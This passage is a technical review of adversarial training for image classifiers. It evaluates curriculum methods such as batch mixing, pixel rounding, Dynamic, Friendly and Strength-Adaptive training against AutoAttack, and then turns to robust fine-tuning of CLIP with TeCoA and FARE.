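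Their remedy was batch mixing, which keeps the earlier attacks in every batch. If PGDᵢ(x) is the image after an i-step attack, the loss in lesson *l* is

$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,\mathrm{PGD}_i(x),y)\right]$$

The last CIFAR-10 lesson split each batch of 200 images among eight attack strengths, from zero to seven steps, with 25 images at each. This averaged 3.5 attack steps per image, half as many as in plain seven-step training.

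Mixing stopped the forgetting. On SVHN, ResNet-50 resisted every attack of up to ten steps on 79.02% of images, up from 10.72% without mixing. On CIFAR-10, where forgetting was milder, the share for attacks of up to seven steps rose from 67.48% to 73.36%. But these tests used only the attacks from training, and the networks did very badly against longer ones.

### Rounding the input

Adding more lessons could not solve this problem, because an attacker can always run PGD for more steps than were used in the last lesson. Cai and colleagues instead reduced the number of different images the network could receive, by rounding every pixel value to 4 bits (16 possible levels) at test time. They argued that a strong attack and a weak one would then often produce the same rounded image, so a network that had learned to resist the weak attack would also resist the strong one.

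Cai and colleagues do not spell out the rounding rule. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) give a common one in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. For k levels and a pixel value x between 0 and 1, it is

$$T(x)=\frac{\lfloor (k-1)x+0.5\rfloor}{k-1}$$

With k = 16, the levels are 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, and the rounding boundaries are 8.5 from each level. The value 102 is one of the levels. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move it anywhere from 94 to 110, but every value in that range rounds back to 102, so the attack has no effect on that value.

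Most values lie between levels. A value of 108 also rounds to 102, but raising it by 3 takes it past the boundary at 110.5, so it rounds to 119 instead. The network's input then changes by 17, more than twice the attacker's whole budget of 8. With that budget, an attacker can push any of the 240 values between levels to a neighbouring level, and only the 16 values that sit on a level are safe.

Rounding does not reduce the average change. Suppose an attacker raises every value by 8, and the values are evenly spread and away from the ends of the scale. After rounding, eight in every 17 values rise by 17 and the rest don't change, so the average increase is still 8. Rounding makes the perturbation coarser, which can make an attack fail if it was computed without rounding, but the output of a linear unit that adds up thousands of inputs would still shift by about as much.

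A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they are evenly spread, about 2,880 of them give the attacker a choice between two levels, which makes roughly 10⁸⁶⁷ different rounded images. A network cannot memorise a useful fraction of these, so Cai and colleagues' argument depends on strong and weak attacks choosing nearly the same ones.

### What each part contributed

Cai and colleagues tested their networks with a white-box optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, thirteen versions of PGD with between one and 100 steps, and black-box attacks. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images on which all of these fail. The authors also ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

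| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with rounding | DenseNet-161 | DenseNet-161 with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 45.39% | 46.27% | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Mixing without the curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum with mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% | 1.20% | 69.27% |

Without rounding, the curriculum made both networks worse. On its own, it lowered ResNet-50's score by about four points compared with plain PGD training, and with mixing it left the network with almost no robustness. The network trained with mixing had resisted every attack of up to seven steps on 73.36% of images, so its score fell by about 70 points when the test included other attacks. With plain PGD training, the drop was less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, then, the curriculum overfitted to the attack more than plain PGD training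 did, although it was meant to correct that problem.

Rounding reverses the ranking. It adds about one point to the networks trained without the curriculum, around 20 to those trained with it, and more than 60 when the curriculum includes mixing. Cai and colleagues took this as evidence that the three parts work best together. But rounding happens only at test time, so the last row compares the same trained network with and without a simple filter in front of it.

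On SVHN, rounding raised the worst-case accuracy of the curriculum with mixing from 0.43% to 75.66% with ResNet-50 and from 0.25% to 74.58% with DenseNet-161. It also raised plain PGD training from 40.38% to 61.86% with DenseNet-161, but made no difference with ResNet-50. The attack budget on SVHN was 12, enough to push even a value exactly on a level across the boundary 8.5 away. Protection of individual values therefore cannot explain these gains.

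### Is the gain gradient masking?

Rounding can cause gradient masking because its output is flat between boundaries, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If an attacker computes gradients through the rounding, this form of PGD never leaves the original image. Ignoring the rounding gives usable gradients, but PGD then optimises the perturbation for a different network from the one being attacked. Cai and colleagues do not say how their white-box attacks handled the rounding.

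Their explanation for why rounding works makes masking more plausible. They may be right that, after rounding, 100-step PGD often ends up at the same image as seven-step PGD. That would make 100-step PGD a worse attack, but it wouldn't remove the other rounded images that fool the network, and an attacker who took the rounding into account could still look for them.

Chen and colleagues tried such an attack on rounding in general, using Athalye and colleagues' technique of computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the rounding. At a budget of 8, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 45.50% without rounding and 47.11% with rounding to 16 levels. An ordinarily trained network, which they attacked with a budget of only 2, scored 4.20% without rounding and 6.72% with it. This second network is closer to the one trained by the curriculum with mixing, which is also fragile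 without rounding. Rounding added 2.5 points to the ordinarily trained network's score, compared with 63 for the curriculum with mixing.

Rounding can be an effective defence on simpler images. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues rounded pixels to only two levels, and the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network under attack rose from 0.00% to 75.39%. Most pixels in that dataset are nearly black or nearly white, so an attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't push them past the midpoint. CIFAR-10 photographs have pixels of every shade, and many lie close to a rounding boundary wherever the levels are set.

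Cai and colleagues' tests provide some evidence against masking. They included black-box attacks built on a substitute network, which masking does not block. Cai and colleagues also used such attacks to criticise another defence, which converts pixel values into discrete codes. That defence had a reported accuracy of 94.77% under white-box attacks on SVHN but only 48.67% under black-box ones, a classic sign of masking. Their own method passed this test, at least in the sense that no combination of their attacks brought its accuracy below 65% on CIFAR-10.

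This is only modestly reassuring, because perturbations computed on another network are usually much less effective. Wang and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 network trained with plain PGD. Its accuracy was 40.02% under 20-step PGD computed on the network itself and 65.60% when the attack was computed on a substitute network. A defence that blocked white-box attacks but not transferred ones could therefore look about 25 points more robust than it was.

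Chen and colleagues did not test a curriculum-trained network, so it is still an inference that most of the reported gain is masking. Cai and colleagues knew that others had broken rounding when it was the only defence, but claimed that it worked in combination with their training. Only an attack adapted to the full method could refute that claim directly.

Later papers do not separate the curriculum's effect from the effects of mixing and rounding. In 2019, Wang and colleagues re-tested the method, which they described without mentioning mixing or rounding, and found 46.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reprinted that figure. The 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues lists the original 69.27% as accuracy under seven-step PGD without mentioning rounding, so a reader would naturally credit the whole improvement to the curriculum.

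### Did the weak attacks help at all?

Cai and colleagues plotted accuracy over time to show that starting with weak attacks prevents overfitting. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training was more accurate at first. The curriculum overtook it after lesson 4, around the time plain training peaked, and later exceeded 60%. None of the ResNet-50 networks without rounding in the ablation came near 60%, so the curve presumably includes rounding. If so, it can't separate the effect of the order of attacks from that of rounding.

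One result without rounding does favour weak attacks. Plain PGD training of ResNet-50 on SVHN barely improved training accuracy over a long period and ended with a worst-case accuracy of 19.59%. Mixing clean images and weak attacks into every batch from the start, with no curriculum, raised worst-case accuracy to 32.65%. Easier examples may help a network that otherwise learns almost nothing. But with DenseNet-161, where plain training worked better, the same change lowered worst-case accuracy from 40.38% to 29.03%.

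Theory does not settle the question either. *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2024) describes theoretical understanding of the strategy as limited and offers new bounds on how well networks trained this way generalise. Such bounds would not show whether an attack missed adversarial examples in the 2018 tests.

The evidence on clean accuracy is a little better. Compared with ordinary training, the full method lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.70% to 90.36% with DenseNet-161, and from 94.31% to 88.49% with ResNet-50. On SVHN, it lowered accuracy by 1.45 points with DenseNet-161 and 0.36 points with ResNet-50. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had lost 7.9 points on CIFAR-10.

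Cai and colleagues attributed the small loss of clean accuracy to the unmodified images in their training, which make up all of lesson 0 and an eighth of each batch in the last CIFAR-10 lesson. That is plausible, since training on clean images directly rewards classifying them correctly. But they did not report clean accuracy for plain PGD training on the same two networks, or for any of the partial versions in the ablation, so the smaller loss might come from the curriculum, the mixing or the choice of network. If the unrounded network was as fragile as its 1.20% worst-case accuracy suggests, it may also have kept its clean accuracy largely because it never became robust.

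## Do later curricula improve the balance in single-modality networks?

The 2018 curriculum used the number of steps to measure an attack, which poorly reflects what the attack achieved. Later curricula use the attack's result instead, such as how close it came to a maximum of the loss or whether it changed the network's prediction. Several raised clean accuracy by two to six points, and one cut training time by about three quarters. The gains in robust accuracy are smaller, and they mostly disappear where researchers have checked them with AutoAttack.

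### Measuring how far an attack has converged

Wang and colleagues proposed a measure called FOSC (first-order stationary condition). Suppose PGD has moved an image from x⁰ to xᵏ, and g is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. If the gradient were the same everywhere, moving on to another allowed image x would change the loss by ⟨x − xᵏ, g⟩, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. FOSC is the largest increase still available:

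$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\; g\rangle$$

This needs no search. The move from xᵏ to x equals the move from x⁰ to x minus the move from x⁰ to xᵏ, and only the former depends on x. As with the worst attack on a linear classifier, its largest contribution is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, written ‖g‖₁. Therefore

$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle$$

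The left-hand term estimates the most that any perturbation within the budget could add to the loss, and the right-hand term estimates how much the current perturbation has added. Both estimates use the current gradient.

For a two-pixel image with a budget of 0.1 per pixel and a constant loss gradient of (2, −1), an attacker can increase the loss by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so FOSC is 0.3 at the original image. The perturbation (0.1, 0) increases the loss by 0.2 and reduces FOSC to 0.1. Lowering the second pixel as well gives (0.1, −0.1), which increases the loss by the full 0.3 and reduces FOSC to 0.

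FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, even if that point isn't a maximum. In TRADES, for example, FOSC would be zero at the original image, where the divergence is at its minimum. Oversized scores could also bring FOSC close to zero before PGD had moved. A low FOSC is therefore a sign of a strong attack only if the network doesn't mask its gradients.

Wang and colleagues used ten-step PGD to attack an adversarially trained network on the CIFAR-10 test images, then sorted the resulting adversarial examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As intended, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. When they followed 20 random images through the attack, FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, but the loss levelled off at very different values. The same loss can be the worst possible for one image and far from the worst for another, so the loss alone doesn't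 show whether an attack has finished.

### Dynamic Adversarial Training

During plain PGD training, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Wang and colleagues inferred that strong attacks are easy to find early on and that the network overfits to them. But FOSC grows in proportion to the gradient, so it could also be low because the network's output barely responded to the pixels early in training. Wang and colleagues' inference is supported by a more direct test, in which they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and the final network became more robust. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) describes that improvement as slight.

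Dynamic Adversarial Training turns this into a schedule. At epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC is no higher than

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T'}\right),\; 0\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100. The threshold falls to 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.05 at epoch 90, and is zero for the last 20 epochs. PGD takes at most ten steps, so the method ends as ordinary ten-step PGD training. In the 2018 curriculum, the attacks in each lesson had a wide range of FOSC values, because ten steps, for example, can be enough for one image but too few for another.

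Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem. If every attack ends with a FOSC of at most δ, then after T updates

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

Here L_S is the average worst-case loss on the training set, and Δ is the gap between its starting value and its minimum. The constant σ bounds the noise from using small batches, L and L_θx bound how abruptly the gradients change, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards around its peak in pixel space. Longer training shrinks the first term on the right of the inequality. The second term comes from imperfect attacks and shrinks only if δ does. A small gradient means that the weights have nearly settled, but the network may still not be robust.

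The proof assumes that the gradients change smoothly with the weights and the pixels, that the noise is bounded, and that the loss is strongly concave in the image, so that it curves downwards throughout the budget and has a single peak. Concavity is the hardest to accept, because between the kinks of a ReLU network the scores are linear functions of the pixels, and the cross-entropy of linear scores never curves downwards. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by appealing to distributionally robust optimisation, but there a penalty makes the objective curve downwards, and training with a fixed budget has no such penalty.

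The theorem would not justify the curriculum even if the assumptions held, because the bound improves as δ falls, which is a reason to use strong attacks throughout training. The case for starting with weak attacks has to come from experiments.

### The re-test on two networks

Wang and colleagues compared plain PGD training, the 2018 curriculum and their own method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The C&W column refers to an attack that uses 30 steps of PGD to maximise Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest wrong-class score.

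| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | Plain PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | 2018 curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| 8-layer | Plain PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8-layer | 2018 curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8-layer | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

On WideResNet, the 2018 curriculum lost almost ten points of clean accuracy and 4.5 points under C&W, while gaining 0.3 points under PGD. Dynamic training did better, but it also lost clean accuracy, and it gained 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 under C&W.

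Both curricula raised the small network's clean accuracy by about six points. That network reaches 89.39% with ordinary training, 23 points more than with plain PGD training. Perhaps it was too small to learn much from strong attacks while its weights were still random, and easier examples helped it start learning. Batch mixing also improved a poorly performing ResNet-50 on SVHN, which fits this explanation. WideResNet can learn from strong attacks immediately and would have less to gain, although a comparison of two networks is weak evidence for a rule about size.

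Black-box tests overstate how much the curricula improve robustness. Under 20-step PGD computed on a substitute network, the small network scored 65.60% with plain training, 71.13% with the 2018 curriculum and 72.02% with Dynamic training. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that weak attacks early in training improve robustness. But each score is within 1.3 points of the same network's clean accuracy, so the transferred attacks had little effect, and the gain of about six points comes almost entirely from higher clean accuracy.

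When Wang and colleagues trained and tested the small network with a perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, the advantage of starting with weak attacks tended to shrink. They suggest that the loss is easier to maximise within a smaller budget, so a curriculum has less to improve.

### Stopping at the decision boundary

A falling threshold still requires a choice of how fast it falls. Zhang, Xu and colleagues avoided this choice by using the network's predictions to determine the strength of the attack. Robust error counts a misclassified image as one error, however high its loss, but plain PGD keeps increasing the loss after the prediction has changed. It may move an image of a cat deep into the region that the network classifies as dogs, and training then has to separate images that the attack has mixed together.

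One experiment trained an 8-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. Twenty-step PGD thoroughly mixed the classes, while attacks that stopped as soon as the network's prediction changed left them mostly apart.

Their method, Friendly Adversarial Training, looks for the image with the lowest loss among those that the network clearly gets wrong:

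$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x', y) - \min_{k} L(x', k) \ge \rho$$

The minimum over k is the loss for the network's predicted label, so the constraint requires a wrong label to beat the correct one by a margin of ρ. In practice, the method runs PGD for up to K steps and stops τ steps after the image is first misclassified. With K = 10, if an image is first misclassified at step 3, the attack stops at step 3 when τ = 0 and at step 5 when τ = 2. If the image is never misclassified, the attack runs for all ten steps.

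If the network already misclassifies the original image and τ = 0, the attack leaves the image unchanged. Early in training, the network gets many images wrong, so it trains largely on clean or slightly altered ones. As it improves, PGD needs more steps to cause a misclassification, so the attacks become stronger without a preset schedule. The average number of steps did rise during training. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues raised τ, robust accuracy stopped improving at around τ = 2, while clean accuracy kept falling.

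On WideResNet with a training budget of 8/255, the method reached 89.34% clean accuracy, 46.13% under 20-step PGD and 46.82% under C&W. Its clean accuracy was two points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, with nearly identical robustness. Training at 16/255 and testing at 8/255 gave 87.00%, 49.86% and 48.65%, so the gain was in robustness instead. Plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 failed at budgets above about 15/255, but training with the friendly attack still worked.

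The paper's conclusion that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean images is too strong even by its own figures, since ordinary training of a WideResNet reaches 95.2% clean accuracy. Combined with TRADES at β = 6, the method raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.61% to 55.98%, which looks like a small trade-off.

### Fixing the loss instead of the budget

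In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argued that an attack with a fixed budget becomes weaker relative to the network as the network learns to resist it, and that this causes robust overfitting. Their attack instead increases the budget until the loss reaches a fixed value ρ or the budget reaches a cap. It leaves the image unchanged if the loss is already at least ρ. Otherwise it starts with a budget of 2/255, takes three PGD steps and adds another 2/255 if the loss is still below ρ.

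With ρ = 1.5, the attack stops once the network's probability for the correct class falls to about 22%, because −ln 0.22 ≈ 1.5. Reaching that point takes a larger perturbation on a robust network than on a fragile one, so the average budget should grow during training without a schedule.

Training failed to converge when ρ exceeded 2.2. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because robust accuracy has to be lower than clean accuracy. A simpler explanation is that 2.2 is close to ln 10, or about 2.3, which is the loss on every image for a network that gives all ten classes the same probability. If the attack raises every loss to nearly that level, the training images contain little the network can learn from.

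With a cap of 8/255, the method can only weaken attacks, and it does so on images that are easy to push to the target loss, much like the friendly attack. With a higher cap, it strengthens attacks on images that are harder to push to that loss. Yu and colleagues tested the two versions separately and found opposite effects.

### What AutoAttack shows

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared friendly attacks with plain PGD training, using the same network, training settings and stopping rule for both. They increased τ by one at epoch 40 and again at epoch 70. Their PGD test used ten steps, while Yu and colleagues used 20. The last row of the table shows the version of Strength-Adaptive training that did best under AutoAttack without additional techniques.

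| Tested by | Network | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Plain PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Friendly | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Pang and colleagues | WideResNet | Plain PGD | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Pang and colleagues | WideResNet | Friendly | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Plain PGD | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% |
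| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Cap 8/255, ρ = 1.5 | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Cap 14/255, ρ = 1.7 | 76.37% | 56.31% | 48.86% |

The friendly attack offers a good trade-off when robustness is measured only with PGD, since it adds two to four points of clean accuracy and reduces robustness by less than one point. Under AutoAttack, robustness falls by about two points. Pang and colleagues tried two other schedules for τ, and these lost between 2.4 and 2.8 points. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they weakened their attacks, with PGD accuracy rising slightly and AutoAttack accuracy falling by 2.7 points.

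TRADES can make a similar trade-off without a curriculum. In Zhang, Xing and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-18, reducing β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.4 points. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stopping attacks early trades robustness for clean accuracy without improving the balance much.

Strengthening the attacks instead favours robustness over clean accuracy, but the best version gained only 0.6 points under AutoAttack and lost 5.7 points of clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues tried 19 combinations of cap and target loss with plain training, and only eight beat the baseline under AutoAttack, so choosing the best one probably exaggerates the gain. The method also reduced robust overfitting. By the last epoch, AutoAttack accuracy had fallen 5.4 points from its best checkpoint with plain training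 and 1.7 points with the stronger attacks. Early stopping avoids most of this loss without lowering clean accuracy.

Results for Adversarial Training with Early Stopping (ATES) support the sceptical reading. This related method, developed independently at about the same time as the friendly attack, makes its attacks harder as training proceeds. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists a WideResNet trained with ATES at 86.84% clean accuracy and 50.72% under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues' plain PGD network of the same size scored 0.8 points lower on clean images and 1.5 points higher under AutoAttack. Sarkar and colleagues give no AutoAttack score for the 2018 curriculum or Dynamic training, but Dynamic training's advantage almost vanished under C&W on WideResNet, so little of it would probably remain under AutoAttack.

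Friendly Adversarial Training has one good AutoAttack result. Pang and colleagues reproduce a benchmark entry from Zhang, Xu and colleagues with 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% robust accuracy, slightly above the original TRADES network's 53.08%. The clean accuracy suggests that this network combined friendly training with TRADES and was trained at 16/255. Sarkar and colleagues list the same 53.51% beside a friendly network that scored 49.86% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack is the harder test, so the two figures almost certainly belong to different networks.

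Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES, changing only its weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each update. A network of the same size reached 85.49% clean accuracy and 53.94% under AutoAttack, both higher than the friendly version. The effect was larger in plain PGD training of a WideResNet. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19% and changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

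Many of the published comparisons are hard to trust because the methods used different training settings. Pang and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.0001 for Dynamic training, 0.0002 for Mądry and colleagues and for the friendly attack, and 0.0005 for the 2018 curriculum. Changing such a setting can affect robustness by more than most of the claimed gains. Comparisons in which one group trained every network with the same settings deserve much more trust, and in those the curricula mainly raised clean accuracy.

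### Raising the budget gradually

An ε-schedule is a simpler curriculum that starts with a small perturbation budget and doesn't change the attack algorithm. Pang and colleagues raised the budget linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by at most 0.3. On WideResNet, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5. Differences this small could easily come from random variation between training runs.

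A 20-epoch warm-up may be too short to matter, since 90 epochs of full-strength training follow it. Li and colleagues tried a much longer one, with a budget of 4/255 for 70 epochs and 8/255 afterwards. Accuracy under 50-step PGD was 52.14%, compared with 51.74% for a constant budget, and clean accuracy was 0.3 points lower. The standard deviations of robust accuracy across five runs were 0.28 and 0.17 points, so this gain is also close to the noise.

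All of these warm-up tests used convolutional networks, which build an image's features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The results are therefore weak evidence about vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer.

### Saved computation

If weak attacks early in training do no harm, they can at least save time. FGSM is the obvious choice because it takes little compute, but a network trained on it may suddenly lose nearly all its resistance to PGD. Li and colleagues found that a network can recover from this collapse within a few batches if the attack finds useful gradients again. Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget helps with this, but not reliably.

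They therefore tested the network with PGD after every 20 batches. If robust accuracy on a validation batch had dropped by more than ten points, they trained on ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches and then returned to FGSM. They used this procedure for 70 epochs at 4/255 and switched to full PGD training at 8/255 shortly before the learning rate fell. Early stopping ended training at epoch 78, so they trained on PGD for fewer than ten epochs, not counting the occasional 20-batch periods earlier.

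| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD throughout | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM, then PGD | 83.18% | 53.09% | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD throughout | 85.27% | 54.10% | 998 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | FGSM, then PGD | 85.91% | 55.13% | 238 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | PGD throughout | 61.92% | 26.60% | 1,014 |
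| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | FGSM, then PGD | 61.01% | 28.88% | 257 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD throughout | 45.34% | 21.62% | 2,100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM, then PGD | 46.73% | 21.82% | 592 |

The mixed schedule took about a quarter of the time and was at least as robust in every row. Its robustness gains of up to 2.3 points were measured only with PGD, and the friendly attack results show that AutoAttack can reverse such a comparison. The time saving is much larger and does not depend on which attack is used for testing. If AutoAttack lowered the robust scores by two points, many users would still accept that for training four times as fast.

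Curricula don't always save time. The friendly attack saves time by skipping steps once an image has crossed the decision boundary. But the Strength-Adaptive attack starts with a budget of zero and increases it, so with a cap of 14/255 it may need 21 PGD steps for a single image.

Sarkar and colleagues reported an even larger saving in training time with a different kind of curriculum. Instead of using multi-step attacks during training, they used a second, already trained network to mark the pixels that matter most for each image's label. Training pushed the new network to be sensitive only to those pixels, and the share of marked pixels that counted shrank in stages to 50%. They reported 90.63% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.71% under AutoAttack, in 10% to 20% of the usual training time. If other groups can reproduce it, this result is better than those of all the attack curricula on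 all three measures. Some caution is reasonable because JARN, another method in the same comparison that trains on the pattern of gradients, scored 67.20% under FGSM but 0.26% under AutoAttack.

In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) left out the early attacks altogether, training on clean images at first and switching to ten-step PGD later. This mostly matched or exceeded the accuracy of regular adversarial training on both clean and adversarial images. They also found that a fully trained robust network classified adversarial examples from the first epochs about as well as clean images. This is weaker evidence that those examples were useless for training, since perturbations computed for one set of weights often fail on another.

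In Gupta and colleagues' measurements, 155 epochs on a WideResNet took 2.2 hours with clean images and 14.7 hours with PGD. Switching from clean images to PGD at epoch 90 would therefore take about 7.4 hours, and they report training up to 2.5 times as fast overall. But when they switched after the learning rate had dropped, both clean and robust accuracy were lower. They concluded that one cannot add the attacks after finishing ordinary training, because the weight updates are by then too small for the network to adapt.

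## How is robust optimisation applied to CLIP?

Few groups can afford to repeat CLIP's training on 400 million images, so researchers use robust fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from pretrained weights. They set a new learning-rate schedule, which avoids the problem Gupta and colleagues had when they switched to PGD late. They usually freeze the text encoder and train only the image encoder. Their main choice is what the attack should try to damage, since CLIP has no fixed labels.

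### Sentences as labels

Suppose a task has K classes, described by texts t₁ to t_K. The score of class k for an image x is

$$s_k(x) = \cos\left(\phi_\theta(x),\, \psi(t_k)\right)$$

where φ_θ is the image encoder with weights θ, and ψ is the text encoder. The texts don't change during an attack, so their vectors act as a fixed last layer and PGD needs no modification. In the earlier example, a photograph had a similarity of 0.26 with "A photo of a dog." and 0.24 with "A photo of a wolf." *TIMA* (2024) measures an attack's effect by subtracting the correct class's similarity from the highest wrong one. That margin starts at −0.02 here, and the attack succeeds once it rises above zero.

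The outer minimisation is harder to transfer, because CLIP has to handle class lists that nobody has written yet. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, express this by averaging over tasks T, each with its own images and classes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

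The attacker knows the task's class list, but the defender has to choose θ without it. Nobody can sample from all future tasks, so researchers fine-tune on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and test on others. Zero-shot accuracy, clean or robust, is the average accuracy on those other datasets. A low training loss is therefore weaker evidence of test accuracy than it is for a classifier tested on the same classes it was trained on.

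### TeCoA: attacking the match with the class name

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced the first method of this kind, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It turns each class name into a sentence and applies cross-entropy to the similarities. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write its objective as

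$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x_i+\delta)}}\right]$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with similarities as the class scores. The formula omits CLIP's temperature, which scales the similarities. Without it, even an image vector that pointed exactly towards the right text and exactly away from the other 999 ImageNet texts would give the right class a probability of only 0.7%, so training presumably includes it.

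*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review, describes TeCoA as changing the aim from classifying attacked images correctly to keeping images and texts aligned. On the training classes the two aims are nearly the same, because CLIP predicts the class whose text is best aligned with the image. The practical difference is that TeCoA keeps the last layer fixed. Adversarial training of an ordinary classifier changes every layer, including the last, so the image vectors could drift away from anything the text encoder produces. With TeCoA, the image vectors have to fit the existing text vectors, so users can still swap in new class names afterwards.

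Fixed text vectors can also make training harder. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* reports that using them unmodified as targets for an image model gave poor results because they were too similar to one another. Its solution includes an algorithm that spreads them apart.

Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder and learns extra input values. Fine-tuning did better than prompt tuning when the loss used text, but worse when it did not. They reported an average robustness gain of more than 31 points over CLIP across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

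They had fine-tuned ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's smaller vision transformers, on ImageNet for ten epochs, using two steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues re-tested this encoder on 13 zero-shot datasets, its average robust accuracy at 1/255 was 38.2%, compared with 0.3% for the original CLIP, but its clean accuracy had fallen from 64.1% to 50.3%. Schlarmann's team then trained their own version for two epochs with ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 53.2%, up from 35.8% for the earlier encoder, but its average robust accuracy on the zero-shot datasets was again 38.2%.

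Schlarmann and colleagues identify two gaps in the TeCoA loss. First, it covers only the texts on the training list, so fine-tuning can badly distort an image's similarity to any other text. For example, accuracy on clean photographs of car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9% in a larger encoder they trained with TeCoA at 4/255. Second, the loss does not depend on the length of the image vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Fine-tuning could double the length of one vector and halve that of another without changing any prediction. A language model that receives the vectors without rescaling them would then get very different inputs.

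### FARE: attacking the image vector

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), the method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed, uses neither labels nor text. If φ₀ is the original image encoder, which stays frozen, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi_\theta(x_i+\delta) - \phi_0(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

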